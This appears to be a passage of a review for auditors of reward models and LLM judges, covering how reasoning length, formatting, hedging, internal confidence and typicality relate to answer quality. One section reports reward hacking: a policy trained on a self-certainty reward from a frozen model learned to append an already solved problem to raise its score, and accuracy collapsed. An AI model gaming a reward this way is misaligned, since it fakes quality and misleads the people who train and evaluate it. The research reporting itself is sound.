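Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, generated ten responses to each of 150 problems, 30 from each of five benchmarks, using two small models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger model R1. For each problem that a model solved only some of the time, they compared the average lengths of its right and wrong responses. Wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model.

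*Re²* (2026) found a correlation in the same direction with 128 responses per problem, at several levels of difficulty. Its case studies suggest an explanation. Long traces typically followed an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach, and the model rarely recovered. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found the correlation in most of the models it tested, and it was stronger on harder mathematics questions. The extra length seems to be a result of errors rather than their cause, so cutting a bad trace short would not necessarily make it right. Token limits may also inflate the correlation, because a trace that hits the limit is very long and usually counts as wrong for lack of a final answer.

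The relationship between length and correctness is nonlinear. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) generated ten responses per question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The table shows the rank at which responses were most often correct.

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | Fourth shortest | Second shortest |
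| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | Second shortest | Shortest |

Accuracy thus peaked near the short end of the range, and for over 60% of questions the shortest response was correct. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites this study and four others in which accuracy rises with length and then falls.

The relationship between length and accuracy also differs between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's responses to 500 competition problems into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44% in the longest. The accuracy of QwQ and Qwen3 hardly changed with length. However, each group mixed responses to different problems, so R1's longest group probably contained many of the hardest problems.

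He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, tested three sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K and 500 problems from MATH, and grouped the problems by how often a model solved them. On problems that a model solved more than 25% but at most 75% of the time, accuracy was highest when a response was close to the average length of the correct responses to that problem, or slightly shorter. It fell as responses moved further from that length in either direction. On easier and harder problems, accuracy barely varied with length.

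Part of this result follows from the method. When a model almost always or almost never solves a problem, length can make little difference. He and colleagues also measured each length relative to the correct responses, which makes a peak near the average length of those responses more likely. The result still matters for an auditor because a single slope fitted to a curve that rises and falls can come out near zero. Comparing at least three length bands, separately for problems the model sometimes solves, would reveal the curve.

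### Within one problem and between problems

Comparing responses to the same problem holds difficulty fixed, but length comparisons across problems also reflect difficulty, because harder problems draw longer responses. Su and colleagues found this even among problems that a model always solved. On MATH, DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on questions that both models in the study always solved, and 2,833 on questions that only DeepScaleR always solved.

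As a result, the slope between problems can be positive even when the slope within every problem is negative. The numbers in this table are invented, with ten responses per problem.

| Problem | Right responses | Average tokens, right | Average tokens, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trick question | 4 of 10 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Competition algebra | 6 of 10 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Long calculation | 8 of 10 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

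Within each problem, the wrong responses are longer. But the average response grows from 800 tokens on the trick question to 2,800 on the algebra and 8,400 on the calculation, while accuracy rises from 40% to 60% to 80%. Across all thirty responses, the right ones average 4,333 tokens and the wrong ones 3,500, so longer responses appear to be better. A scorer that favored longer responses would choose a wrong one on all three problems. Scorers usually rank responses to the same prompt, so the slope within problems is the right target.

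This reversal requires the model to do better on problems that take longer. Often it does worse on them, in which case accuracy falls with length both within problems and across them, and pooling exaggerates the effect. In Su and colleagues' pooled results for DeepScaleR on MATH, right responses averaged 2,460 tokens and wrong ones 6,106. Some of that gap exists because the model failed on hard problems, where its responses would have been long anyway.

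Length comparisons can also mislead when different models write the two responses. Huang and colleagues drew the responses in Long-form RewardBench from more than 15 models, and the right answers in its reasoning pairs were slightly longer than the wrong ones. This may not contradict Yi and colleagues. If stronger models write longer solutions, right answers can be longer on average even if each model's wrong answers are longer than its right ones. An auditor whose scorer will rank several responses from one policy should measure the slope on pairs from one policy.

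### The hidden trace and the visible answer

Many products hide the reasoning trace and show only the text that follows it. The trace and the visible text serve different purposes, so their lengths are separate features.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on examples that went straight from the reasoning trace to the final answer, without the usual summary. The average output fell from 8,295 tokens to 7,475, while accuracy was 69.9% before and 70.1% after. The summary contributed nothing to accuracy, but for a student who can't see the trace, it may be the only explanation of how the answer was reached.

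Fradkin and colleagues measured the length of the responses that Arena showed to voters, so their positive slope describes visible text. Yi and colleagues' negative slope describes outputs that consist mostly of reasoning. Because the slopes describe different kinds of text, comparing them does not show that the meaning of length reverses between chat and mathematics. The French length figures may include hidden reasoning, because Zilinskas and colleagues removed it before measuring formatting and vocabulary but took length from recorded token counts. A test for reversal would need the slope for the visible solution alone, measured within problems, which these studies do not report. An auditor should count visible text and reasoning separately and check which of them the scorer receives.

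### Headings, lists and bold type

Headings help readers find one part of a long guide, and numbered lists help them follow steps. Prose is usually better for a condolence letter or a short story, where the connections between sentences matter and a bulleted list would look out of place. There is little evidence that formatting indicates high quality in some tasks and low quality in others, although these examples suggest that it would.

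Zilinskas and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements by task. They used keyword rules to sort prompts into nine task groups, then estimated how much the odds of winning change when a feature increases by one standard deviation. The table shows six of the groups. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Task | Votes | Bold | Headings | Lists | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
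| Explanation | 44,870 | +27%* | +7%* | +14%* | −1% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15%* | +10%* | +4% | −6%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28%* | +6% | +3% | +13%* |
| Advice | 2,618 | +39%* | −1% | −2% | −2% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −12% | +3% | +12% | +23%* |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16% | +2% | +5% | +10% |

Code blocks are the only candidate for a reversal, because they help in coding and translation and hurt in writing. That makes sense, since a block sets apart text that the user wants to copy and has little use in an essay. But the result for writing is the only significantly negative one among the 45 estimates in the whole analysis, and about one would be expected by chance. Nobody has validated the keyword rules on this dataset, and they left about a third of prompts unclassified. For coding, the standard here is a vote, which may not match whether the program runs.

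Bold type shows no reversal. Its slope was positive in eight of the nine task groups and in all fourteen subjects tested, from education (+15%) to politics (+64%). The estimate for translation was negative, but its interval includes zero.

Some of the apparent benefit of formatting comes from other features. The estimates by task do not control for length, and longer answers tend to have more formatting. Across all French votes, the effect of bold fell from +20% to +11% once the analysis included length and vocabulary. On Arena, Fradkin and colleagues found that headings and lists made almost no difference between answers of equal length and accuracy. The advantage that Findeis and colleagues measured for structured answers on the same site may therefore arise partly because those answers were longer or more accurate.

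*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the effect of formatting directly with 30 pairs of texts that had the same content, one in prose and one with headings, lists or similar markup. Two annotators chose the formatted version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, a 14-point margin over prose with an interval of about ±25 points. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Four of the five LLM judges favoured the formatted version by 17 to 40 percentage points more than the annotators did.

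Users' tastes seem to matter more than the task for some kinds of formatting. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that adding a table, all else equal, raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 54%, but 42% of users would rather not have the table. A table's value varied much less across prompts than across users. Movva and colleagues similarly find that a minority of annotators prefer prose to lists.

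Formatting may matter less as a conversation goes on. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after a single user message, but only 7% after two or more. With length and vocabulary controlled, the figures were 16% and 3%. Users choose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may differ in other ways. None of these figures is specific to small talk, where headings would seem most out of place.

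No one has measured the slope for headings, lists or bold type in fiction. The French "writing" group has no separate category for stories, so its positive result for headings could come entirely from reports and essays. Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that reward models may favour lists even where prose would suit the reader better, but an auditor can't yet say how large that mistake is for short stories. Measuring it would require fiction readers to compare versions of the same story with and without the formatting.

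## Confidence and hedging

A doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis can state it plainly, add a warning that it may be wrong, or wait for more tests. A language model has similar options, and a scorer has to judge which one suits the task.

| Feature | How it appears | When more of it is a good sign |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed confidence | Wording such as "certainly" instead of "I think" | The answer is right about as often as the wording implies |
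| Abstaining | "I don't know", or a question back to the user | The chance of being right is too low for what an error would cost |
| Internal confidence | Probabilities concentrated on a few possible next words | Among answers to the same prompt, the more confident ones are more often right |

Hedging lowers expressed confidence but still gives an answer, so it is different from abstaining.

### When declining to answer is right

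Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining only if this is above zero, which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L)

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) train models with this rule in *Honesty over Accuracy* and call the method Reinforced Hesitation. They suggest L = 1 for homework help and L = 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives thresholds of 50% and 99%.

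An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 on average as homework help, so the model should give it. As a diagnosis, the same answer earns 0.8 − 100 × 0.2 = −19.2 on average, so the model should abstain. The decision switches when L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 4, because the confidence threshold for answering is then exactly 80%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives the penalty for an error from a confidence threshold. If the test instructions are to answer only when confidence exceeds t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t), or 9 points for a threshold of 90%. Many tests deduct nothing for errors, which makes the threshold zero, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know".

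Preference pairs can hide the difference between homework and diagnosis because they record which response was better, not by how much. Suppose a labeller with an answer key compares the 80% answer with "I don't know". The answer wins when it is right, which is 80% of the time in both domains, however harmful an error would be. A reward model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones would therefore learn to score answering about 1.4 points above abstaining in both domains, since σ(1.4) is roughly 80%. It would favour answering whenever p is above 50%, which is the right threshold only if L = 1.

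Counting each pair with a wrong answer L times in the loss would restore the threshold of L/(1 + L). Alternatively, labellers could judge whether answering was a good decision given the chance of error, without checking whether the answer was right.

### Models trained to abstain

Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt is not enough to make models abstain when they should. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points. The questions came from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong, even when abstaining would have earned a higher score. Newer models may respond more to such instructions.

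The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. When trained without the penalty, it almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

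The models tended to abstain on questions they were less likely than usual to get right. On 2,538 competition mathematics problems, a larger model trained with L = 1 usually abstained on 154. The version trained without a penalty was right on 33.6% of its attempts at those problems, compared with 88.5% overall. With L = 10, the model usually abstained on 878 problems, and the unpenalised version was right on 75.2% of its attempts at them. The model therefore gave up many correct answers by abstaining, but 75.2% is still below the threshold of 90.9%.

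The medical results show how the value of abstaining depends on the penalty for an error. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B on multiple-choice medical questions, using a different penalty for each version. The last two columns are calculated from the others and show the points each version would earn per 100 questions.

| Penalty in training | Answered | Wrong, of all questions | Right, when it answered | Points at L = 1 | Points at L = 5 |
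|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 0 | −199 |
| 1 | 53.8% | 21.9% | 59.3% | +10 | −77 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 5.2% | 75.5% | +11 | −10 |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.9% | 87.0% | +5 | +2 |

The version trained with a penalty of 5 abstains far more than the version trained with a penalty of 1. It earns half as many points when each error loses 1 point, but it is the only version with a positive score when each error loses 5. Both columns use the same questions, so changing the deduction for errors is enough to reverse which of these two versions is better. A version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on over 99% of the questions. This was sensible because no version reached 90.9% accuracy on the questions it answered, which is the accuracy needed to break even at that penalty.

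The researchers trained a single model on the mathematics problems to adjust to the penalty stated in its prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. The single model behaved much like one trained on the average penalty, so a model that serves both students and patients may not learn two thresholds just because its prompts state them.

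### Why a hedged answer lies in between

A hedged answer gives the reader the content along with a warning, and its value depends on what the reader does with the warning. Suppose the reader relies on the answer half as much, so that the possible gain and loss both halve. Hedging is then never the best option, because a plain answer is better when its expected score is positive, and abstaining is better when that score is negative.

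Hedging can be the best option if it prompts the reader to check the answer. Suppose that checking subtracts c points from the score and catches every error. A hedged answer then scores 1 − c if it is right and −c if it is wrong, for an average of p − c. This is better than abstaining if p is above c, and better than a plain answer if p is below 1 − c/L. The table shows the best option when c is 0.3, an invented value.

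| Best option | Homework help (L = 1) | Diagnosis (L = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | p below 30% | p below 30% |
| Hedge | p from 30% to 70% | p from 30% to 99.7% |
| Answer plainly | p above 70% | p above 99.7% |

An answer with an 80% chance of being right should be left unhedged in homework help, where a hedge lowers its expected score from 0.6 to 0.5. As a diagnosis, it should carry a hedge, which raises its expected score from −19.2 to 0.5. In general, adding a hedge changes the expected score by L(1 − p) − c, where p is the probability that the answer is right, L is the loss a hedge prevents if the answer is wrong, and c is the penalty for hedging. Hedging therefore helps only when errors are serious or likely enough to outweigh that penalty.

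The value of a hedge depends heavily on whether the reader can check the answer. A patient with no doctor to ask can't verify a diagnosis, so a hedge gives little protection and the choice is again between answering and abstaining.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a general honesty rubric that ranks wrong answers and admissions of ignorance in a similar order. On a scale from 1 to 5, a confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, an unconfident one gets 2 and "I don't know" gets 3. The rubric applies the same scale to every kind of task, so it doesn't account for the greater harm of a wrong diagnosis.

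Hedges also need to fall on the wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with people who worked with a model over several turns and could accept or reject its answers. In one condition, an oracle with access to the correct answers added the hedges, and all 36 hedged turns were wrong. In another, the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges, which fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. With the model's hedges, acceptance fell by 15.8 percentage points on the errors they flagged and by 18.4 points on correct turns. People were about as good at telling right from wrong as without hedges. Neither drop was statistically significant, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

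### Hedging as a sign of error

In factual question answering, hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 questions to five open-weight models. They asked each question in full and again with a key detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%.

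The relationship is weak, however. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one has the less certain wording 56% of the time, counting ties as half. This corresponds to a target slope for hedging of about −12 points. Such pairs mix answers to different questions, so question difficulty could explain part of the slope. But in a regression that allowed for differences between questions and between models, the odds of a hedge were still 2.45 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

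The absence of a hedge is weak evidence that an answer is correct, since 75.3% of the wrong answers had none. When the key detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. The error rate among the answers they gave rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, which was not a significant increase.

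Hedging in a reasoning trace is a separate feature from hedging that warns a reader. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, counted words such as "wait" and "hmm" in the traces of several reasoning models. On visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more of these markers per 1,000 characters than right ones, after controlling for puzzle, model and trace length. On a test of relational reasoning, the clearest signs of failure were repeated phrases and a narrower vocabulary, but each model made only five to eight errors, so that test gives little information about hedging.

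No study seems to have measured whether experts or their rubrics reward careful hedging in medicine, law and science, where one would most expect them to. Sadi and colleagues included clinical and legal questions but reported their hedging results for all topics together. The medical results from Mohamadi and colleagues concern abstaining on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how a clinician would judge a cautious sentence. Movva and colleagues found opposite slopes for definitive statements on Reddit and in PRISM, but these come from general readers and from two different features. The formula L(1 − p) − c predicts that the effect of hedging reverses when errors are harmful enough, but nobody has yet confirmed this with expert judgments.

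An auditor should also distinguish whether the answers that models choose to hedge are better or worse from whether adding a hedge to a given answer improves it. These two relationships can have opposite signs. For example, a clinician may want a model to hedge its doubtful diagnoses, even though those diagnoses will still be wrong more often than the ones it states plainly.

An auditor could measure the second slope by writing each clinical answer in four versions: right and plain, right and hedged, wrong and plain, and wrong and hedged. Clinicians would then compare the plain and hedged versions without being told whether the answer was right. They should prefer the plain version when the answer is right and they recognise it as right, and the hedged version when the answer is wrong. The overall slope would depend on how often the policy is wrong and how much the clinicians care about errors.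 Repeating the test on trivia, with the same share of wrong answers, would show whether the slope changes sign when errors matter less.

### How LLM judges treat hedged answers

LLM judges have tended to mark hedged answers down even when the hedge was irrelevant to the task. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of how judges respond to epistemic markers (phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently"). The paper used five judges that are now several generations old.

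The first part of EMBER has 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to factual questions. GPT-4o added a marker of certainty to one copy of each answer and a marker of uncertainty to another, and people checked the results. The judge was given a reference answer and had to label the response correct or incorrect. The second part has 823 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to an instruction, and the judge had to pick the correct one.

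The table shows how often each judge was right. The first three columns of figures cover the 844 correct answers from GPT-4. The last two cover the pairs, first without markers and then with an uncertainty marker on the correct response only.

| Judge | No marker | Certainty | Uncertainty | Pairs, no marker | Pairs, correct response hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
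| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Most of the judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers contained markers of certainty or uncertainty, and uncertainty markers usually reduced acceptance more. GPT-4-turbo was a partial exception. It accepted slightly more of the hedged answers when it judged them one at a time, but it still penalised hedging when it compared answers in pairs.

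The same bias could make hedges seem to improve a judge's accuracy if an auditor tested the judge only on wrong answers. GPT-4o correctly rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they had no marker and 88.6% when they had a marker of uncertainty.

Markers of certainty or uncertainty hardly affected human judges, whose accuracy on 100 of the answers was 87.3% with no marker, 87.3% with certainty and 87.0% with uncertainty. But hedging could change which model an LLM judge preferred. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. This fell to 22.8% when GPT-4o's responses had markers of uncertainty.

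EMBER does not show a reversal between domains. Its judges had to decide only whether the content was correct. The markers were unrelated to correctness, so they should not have affected the verdict, and penalizing hedging was a mistake in both parts. Some markers, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", may also have read like abstentions, which could explain part of the drop.

No one seems to have rerun EMBER on the judges of 2026, but related tests suggest that the problem may remain. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges and reward models for 12 biases, including assertiveness bias, a preference for very confident answers over hedged ones. They counted only pairs that the judge had ranked correctly before they altered them, which separates bias from ignorance of the answer. They found significant biases overall, with large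 differences between judges.

Under their definition, confident wording is irrelevant to quality. That is reasonable when one answer is clearly right and the other clearly wrong, but it would be a poor standard for a diagnosis that is genuinely uncertain. A judge that ignores hedges could pass the test and still fail to reward a warning that a patient needs.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compared older and newer judges on twelve general bias tests, including tests of response position and emotional tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, and GPT-4o changed 8.7 more. The median for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, was 9.7. The typical newer judge was therefore less biased than GPT-3.5 Turbo but no better than GPT-4o, though these results are only weak evidence about hedging in particular.

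Reward models penalise hedging. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty can also push a policy towards overconfidence.

### Internal confidence as a reward

Answer keys and software tests are expensive to produce, so some researchers have trained policies to increase their own internal confidence instead. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their method Intuitor. It scores a response by its self-certainty:

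self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's probability distribution for the next token, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Self-certainty is zero if the model considers every token equally likely and rises as its probabilities concentrate on a few. Each training step works as follows:

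1. The policy writes several responses to one problem.
2. The method computes the self-certainty of each response.
3. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes the responses with above-average self-certainty more probable.

The method never checks whether an answer is right. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and compared the result with ordinary training on correct answers. The table gives accuracy in each case.

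| Test | Before training | Intuitor | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

Rewarding confidence on mathematics improved both mathematics and code, so these results give no sign of a reversal between the two.

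The reward was easy to exploit when a fixed copy of the original model computed it. After about 100 steps, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its response, which raised the response's average self-certainty. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues did not see this when the evolving policy computed its own reward.

Later studies found that accuracy can fall even with an evolving reward. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried self-certainty and two similar rewards on the same mathematics problems. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes below its starting point. Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extensive mathematical training, was an exception and kept improving.

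Their counts for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500 suggest that the early gain from training on confidence came mostly from better formatting. The number of correct answers in the required format went from 260 before training to 288 at step 20 and 261 at step 40. If correct answers in the wrong format also count, the totals are 291, 289 and 261, so training did not increase the number of correct answers. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but its right and wrong totals for step 40 appear to be swapped.)

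The policy also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second look at an earlier step. The researchers think that losing them made the model more likely to stick with a wrong first idea. This could be compatible with Wang's finding that failed traces contain more hedge words, because a model may write "wait" more often when its reasoning is going wrong and still need the word to correct its mistake. A scorer that penalised the word because it is associated with failure could make failure more common.

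In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B with Intuitor, and self-certainty rose while accuracy on mathematics fell to zero. They also tested a more selective method, which compares responses at several levels of certainty and rewards only those that beat most of the others. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this method ended training with an average accuracy of 39.2% across 12 benchmarks, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor at its best checkpoint. Internal confidence evidently still contained useful information that was lost when its average was maximised.

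In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They compared training on four confidence rewards with training on software test results. One of the four was the average log-probability per token, the usual measure of typicality.

The confidence rewards worked at first. The best of them reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, while training on test results reached 15.4% at step 100. Scores under all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and the model trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. By step 100, the average response had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Short responses made it easier to be confident, but they left out reasoning that hard problems need.

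This decline is a case of over-optimisation, in which training pushes a proxy so far that it stops tracking quality. Jin and colleagues' results don't fit a reversal between domains, in which the more confident of two solutions to the same problem would usually be right in mathematics and usually wrong in code. Accuracy on code rose before it fell, and performance on competition mathematics worsened in the same runs. Training on self-certainty also raised confidence in both right and wrong solutions, so confidence became less useful for telling them apart.

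The timing of the switch to a better reward mattered too. When Jin and colleagues moved from self-certainty to test results after 50 steps, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as when they used test results from the start. When they switched after 105 steps, it reached only 12.0%.

An auditor can distinguish a reversal from over-optimisation by measuring the within-problem slope of internal confidence in each domain, before training and at later checkpoints. The slope points to a reversal if it is negative in one domain from the start, and to over-optimisation if it starts positive in both and shrinks during training. In the second case, stopping earlier may be enough to keep the gains.

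## Fluency and typicality

A text is fluent if it reads smoothly and typical if a language model gives it a high probability. Both seem likely to indicate good writing in some domains and bad writing in others. A warning label should use the expected words in the expected order, but a short story that does the same may bore its readers. So far, however, measurements don't show that fiction readers prefer the less typical of two stories. The harm from typicality is easier to see across many stories, when models keep writing nearly the same one.

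### Computing typicality

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The text's average log-probability is the mean of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually followed. The table shows three ways to continue "The snow fell", with invented probabilities and each word counted as one token.

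| Continuation | Probability of each word | Sum of logarithms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| softly on the roof | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.05 | −7.0 | −1.75 |
| upward past the roof | 0.001, 0.05, 0.50, 0.02 | −14.5 | −3.63 |
| roof the softly on | 0.0001, 0.01, 0.0005, 0.10 | −23.7 | −5.93 |

A sentence about snow falling upward is fluent but improbable, while the scrambled continuation is neither fluent nor probable. A text can also be probable but poor, as when a model keeps repeating a sentence and each repetition makes the next more likely.

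Researchers often report average log-probability as surprise or perplexity. Surprise is the average without its minus sign, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm), and perplexity is e raised to the surprise. The "softly" continuation has a perplexity of about 6, which means the average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among six equally likely words.

The score depends on which model computes it and on what that model has already read. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) at first scored stories without their prompts. A response that began and ended with "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token because the model could not anticipate the subject. Short texts therefore looked unpredictable merely because they were short, and an auditor who leaves out the prompt will partly measure length. The researchers corrected this by placing the prompt before each story and averaging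 over only the story's tokens.

### Why the most probable text is rarely the best

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of ten flips is ten heads, yet few people would expect to see it. Six heads and four tails is a much more common result, because 210 different sequences produce it and together they occur 25% of the time. Ten heads have an average surprise of 0.51 nats per flip. Six heads and four tails have 0.67, which is the coin's entropy, or its expected surprise per flip.

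Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, hypothesize that text sounds human if its total surprise is close to the entropy of human language. Text with much less surprise is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow. Quality should therefore rise with probability up to a point and then fall.

The researchers tested the hypothesis using GPT-2 to write stories and BART to summarise news articles. Some of their methods for choosing words favoured the most probable text, and others sampled more freely. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7. For stories, the human-written texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated texts were mostly too probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than texts outside it. The researchers report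 supporting results for the summaries.

Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were much less probable than expected from the entropy, so there is little evidence that quality falls for such texts. Raters also scored the stories for fluency and naturalness, not for plot or originality, so the result describes how human a story sounds more than how good it is.

If quality rises and then falls as text becomes less probable, sampling different parts of the curve in different domains can make the sign appear to reverse. Suppose that quality peaks at 3 nats per token in every domain, but a cautious policy writes stories at 1 to 2 nats and an erratic policy writes code at 4 to 5. The less probable of two stories will then usually be better, as will the more probable of two programs. An auditor would find opposite slopes, although both domains have the same peak. As with the length of reasoning traces,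 comparing several probability bands within each domain would reveal the curve.

### Probability and reward in aligned models

GPT-2 and BART had no training on human preferences. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, extend the analysis to models that have. They take the logarithm of the formula for the optimal policy q, where p is the original model's probability and r is the reward:

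log q = log p + r/β − constant

In a large sample of texts from q, the average of log q is almost certainly close to a fixed number. The averages of log p and r/β must therefore have a nearly fixed sum, so one can rise only if the other falls. If β is 0.5, raising the average reward by 0.1 lowers the average log-probability of a whole text under the original model by 0.2 nats.

Tan and colleagues confirmed the trade-off in small artificial models and in openly available models trained on human feedback. Developers can adjust the balance by changing the sampling method, for example by drawing only from the most probable words.

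"Quality" in this result means a reward model's score, so a biased reward model would produce the same trade-off. The trade-off is also between averages over large samples. Tan and colleagues predict and observe Simpson's paradox, the same kind of mismatch between pooled and within-group slopes that affects length in mathematics. An auditor therefore can't use the trade-off to judge which of two responses to one prompt is better.

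### When the conventional answer is the good one

If a question has one right answer that many people have written down, that answer is usually also the probable one, and an unusual answer is more likely to be a mistake. This applies to the boiling point of water, the standard way to open a file in Python and the usual wording of a confidentiality clause. Conventional form also helps readers who have to act quickly, as with dosage instructions. Popular misconceptions are an exception because they are probable but wrong.

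In fiction, many stories can answer one request equally well, so probability is a weaker sign of quality. Readers may also want a turn of plot or phrase they could not have predicted. Both reasons suggest that typicality should count for less in fiction, and perhaps that its target slope should be negative.

In the available measurements, readers tended to rate more predictable stories slightly higher, not lower. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected readers' ratings of 200 short stories on 11 dimensions, such as originality and effectiveness. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, had weak negative correlations with almost all of them, the strongest being −0.23 for effectiveness.

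In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the perplexity of creative and uncreative texts in three domains. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Domain | Creative texts | Perplexity | Uncreative texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narratives | Written by people | 7.03 (3.97) | Written by models | 7.36 (4.03) |
| Practical problems | Unconventional solutions | 13.98 (4.65) | Conventional solutions | 14.11 (4.85) |
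| Research papers | Accepted by a conference | 8.62 (1.62) | Rejected | 8.50 (1.59) |

The sign for research papers differs from the other two, but every difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow normal distributions, the perplexity slopes are roughly −5, −2 and +4 percentage points, all too small to distinguish from zero with samples of this size. The labels are also indirect. Human authorship stands in for creativity in the narratives and acceptance does in the papers, although the researchers matched the papers on soundness and presentation scores. They also rephrased the practical solutions into a consistent style, which may have removed some of the difference in typicality.

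An average over readers may hide opposite preferences. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's choices from 17 text features. The readers fell into two groups. The group of mostly lay readers gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the group of mostly experts gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. Like the weights in *PrefPalette*, these weights have no sign, so they don't show whether experts prefer less typical stories.

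### Typicality bias in preference data

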